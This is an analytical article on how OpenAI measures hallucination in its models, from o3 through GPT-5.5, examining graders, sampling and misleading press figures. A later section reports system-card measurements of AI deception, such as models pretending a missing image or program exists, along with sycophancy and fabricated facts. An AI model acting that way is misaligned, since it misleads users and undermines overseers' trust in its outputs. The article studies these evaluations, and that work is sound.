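OpenAI published these results to show that GPT-5 was an improvement, so it had a reason to choose a test on which both older models, o3 and GPT-4o, looked bad. OpenAI had no obvious reason to favour either older model over the other, so its interest matters less when comparing those two. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

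The chart's title refers to production traffic, but the card's text describes prompts representative of it. OpenAI appears to have given old prompts to each model and graded the new answers, instead of grading answers that users had received. This makes the comparison fairer, because every model faces the same requests, but the rates describe ChatGPT only approximately. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the launch post for a later model, OpenAI warns that it ran its benchmarks in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

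The sample may also have been easier than the questions people brought to o3. OpenAI doesn't say which models the original users had chosen, and people who picked a slower reasoning model probably did so for harder work. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose o3 gets 10% of its claims wrong on everyday requests and 20% on research questions. A sample with 27% research questions would give the published 12.7%, but if half of o3's actual use was research, its users would have seen 15%. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of o3's errors by subject that would provide real rates.

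The chart has no row for o1 or o4-mini, so it cannot be used to repeat, for ordinary prompts, the comparison between o3 and o1 that made headlines in April.

### How OpenAI's reporting changed

OpenAI dropped PersonQA from the hallucination sections of its main system cards at about the same time. It published PersonQA results for its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, but the hallucination section of the GPT-5 card, released two days later, has none. The corresponding sections of the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 cards omit both PersonQA and SimpleQA. OpenAI gives no reason for the change in the cards. Prompts from real conversations are a better guide to ordinary use than questions about people, but without PersonQA results for newer models, readers can't tell how the rates have changed since the April figures.

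OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 in December, reports another test on representative ChatGPT prompts and shows the results in charts. Marina Lyubimova listed the main values in an article for the website AIgazine. The table shows them beside the August figures, all measured with web search on.

| Model | Card | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
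|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, gpt-5-thinking's share of incorrect claims fell by three-quarters, while its share of responses with a major error rose by half. An update to the model is unlikely to have caused both changes, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way the grader divides an answer into claims. In August, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, of which about 0.34 were wrong. If it still made 0.34 wrong claims per response in December, the claim-level rate of 1.1% would imply about 31 claims per response. A grader that counted every small detail as a separate claim could produce this increase. In the launch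 post, OpenAI wrote that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. This is true of the December figures, but in August the two rates were almost equal.

o3's claim-level rate of 12.7% is about sixteen times GPT-5.2's 0.8%, but much of that difference may come from the new test. A safer estimate compares both models with gpt-5-thinking, whose claim-level rate was 35% of o3's in August. GPT-5.2's rate was 73% of gpt-5-thinking's in December, which would make it about a quarter of o3's (0.35 × 0.73 = 0.26). The same calculation for responses with a major error gives about a sixth, although the raw figures of 22.0% for o3 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 suggest a quarter. Both estimates assume that the ratio between two models is the same on either version of the test.

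If o3's error rates had changed in the same proportions as gpt-5-thinking's, the December test would have found errors in 3% of its claims, down from 12.7%, and major errors in a third of its responses, up from 22.0%. The published o3 rates therefore depend on OpenAI's choices in August as well as on the model.

Press coverage mixed up the units. Techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, gives "average" hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1, 10.9% for GPT-5.2, and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 with web access. These are evidently shares of responses with a major error, the first three without search. o3's 12.7% is a share of claims, measured with search on, so the matching figure for GPT-5.1 does not mean that the two models hallucinate equally often.

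According to the launch post, 93.9% of GPT-5.2's ChatGPT answers with search were "without errors", compared with 91.2% of GPT-5.1's. The remaining 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches the card's figure for responses with at least one major error, so OpenAI apparently counted answers with only minor errors as free of errors. OpenAI also advertised a 30% reduction in the error rate from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.1 was a weak baseline because it had done worse than gpt-5-thinking with search on. The card's figures imply a reduction of about a fifth from gpt-5-thinking to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wrote in the card only that GPT-5.2 was on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

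OpenAI also used a language model to pick out prompts in five areas, including law, tax and current events, and found that GPT-5.2 with search had a hallucination rate below 1% in each area. If this rate is a share of claims, it is less impressive than it sounds, because the rate for all prompts was already 0.8%.

### Conversations that users had flagged

In 2026, OpenAI's system cards moved away from testing factual accuracy on representative prompts. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't include a separate hallucination test. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, which OpenAI describes as "not a representative slice of all production traffic". The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, also includes a test on flagged cases.

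Comparing two models on conversations that users flagged for the older model's errors favours the newer model. Suppose two equally accurate models answer the same 100 prompts, and each gets 10 wrong, including 4 that both get wrong. If users flag the 10 that the older model got wrong, the newer one will fail on only 4 of them and will seem to make 60% fewer errors. Running the older model again on the flagged prompts doesn't remove this advantage unless its original errors were purely random.

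OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims in such conversations were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. This can't be literally true if more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI probably meant that the rate of wrong claims was 23% lower. The share of responses with an error fell by only 3%, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If errors were spread evenly, about a quarter more claims per response would explain the difference. o3 and GPT-4o showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

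OpenAI's announcements about its faster Instant models gave relative reductions too. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* lists reductions of 26.8% with web data and 19.7% without it in a test that included medicine, law and finance. On flagged conversations, the reductions were 22.5% with web data and 9.6% without it. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations. A halving could take an error rate from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, so readers can't compare these results with o3's 12.7%.

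OpenAI continued to use representative prompts to look for deceptive behaviour, including fabricated facts. Its estimates suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 on these prompts. OpenAI suspects that many of the cases are false positives caused by removing personal details from the conversations, and it planned to investigate. For now, this result is the opposite of the one for GPT-5.5 on flagged prompts.

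### How well other tests forecast errors in use

OpenAI's results for o3 and gpt-5-thinking allow a small check on how well its other tests forecast real use. A test that forecasts it well should show about as much improvement from one model to the next as ChatGPT prompts do. The LongFact and FActScore results with search come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, and Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, lists the HealthBench figures. The last column is o3's error rate divided by gpt-5-thinking's.

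| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, without search | 46% | 40% | 1.2 |
| LongFact, concepts, with search | 4.5% | 0.7% | 6.4 |
| LongFact, objects, with search | 5.1% | 0.8% | 6.4 |
| FActScore, biographies, with search | 5.7% | 1.0% | 5.7 |
| HealthBench, difficult conversations | 12.9% | 1.6% | 8.1 |
| ChatGPT prompts, incorrect claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| ChatGPT prompts, responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 4.6 |

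Every test correctly showed a drop in incorrect claims, but none came close to predicting its size. SimpleQA showed far less improvement than the ChatGPT prompts did, and the other tests showed at least twice as much. GPT-5's training on open-ended factual questions probably helped it more on LongFact and FActScore than on the mixture of requests in ChatGPT. Grader errors may also explain part of the mismatch, since marking a few correct claims as incorrect would be enough to hide a true ratio of 6 or more.

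The public prompts also did not predict the level of error in ChatGPT conversations. With search on, o3 got between 4.5% and 5.7% of its claims wrong on the public prompts, less than half its rate on ChatGPT prompts. A test can therefore understate the errors in ordinary use as well as overstate them. Users may ask about topics that few web pages cover, such as a menu in a particular program, whereas LongFact's broad concepts are easy to look up. The graders also differed. The one OpenAI used for the public prompts marked a claim false only if it found evidence against it.

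OpenAI has published better forecasts for other kinds of behaviour. The GPT-5 card includes a test of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) that uses fixed messages resembling ChatGPT traffic. On this test, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. The test slightly underestimated the improvement, since in early trials with real users sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

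The deception results in the GPT-5.2 system card show how badly an artificial test can mislead. OpenAI measured deception in several ways, including in samples of traffic from pre-release trials.

| Where OpenAI looked for deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts resembling past cases of deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
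| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |

With GPT-5.2, deception rose in the coding and missing-image tests but fell by almost four-fifths in real traffic. OpenAI traced part of the increase to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which prevent a model from mentioning that the image is missing. It also considered some of the coding failures harmless, because the model had tried to build the missing program instead of pretending that it existed. The prompts based on past cases correctly predicted that deception would fall. Williams and colleagues had found prompts of that kind little better than chance at predicting whether harmful content would rise or fall, so this one success is weak evidence that they are reliable.

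Replaying real conversations, the method Williams and colleagues favoured, also introduces errors. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI tested it by having it answer prompts from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. OpenAI uses the results mainly to detect large increases, because users' requests change over time and a replay can't fully recreate the conditions of a conversation. When it tested GPT-5.5 this way, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations it had originally answered, and the rates still differed from those in GPT-5.4's real replies, sometimes considerably. The 12.7% figure for o3 also comes from replayed prompts, so it could differ from the rate in o3's real replies too. OpenAI has published no error rate for o3's logged answers to compare it with.

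Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. No outside study appears to have compared benchmark scores for o3 or o4-mini with their error rates on a sample of real prompts. Outsiders have tested later models on narrower tasks. In an article excerpted by the website Human Progress, a researcher named Asai says that GPT-5, without internet access, fabricated or garbled 39% of its citations in literature reviews, half as many as GPT-4o. This supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o, but it doesn't show how either compares with o3.

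A study of error rates in ordinary ChatGPT conversations would need conversations that users had agreed to share and specialists to check the answers. It would also need to test o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o on the same prompts, with and without search, but OpenAI is withdrawing o1, o3 and o4-mini from the API.
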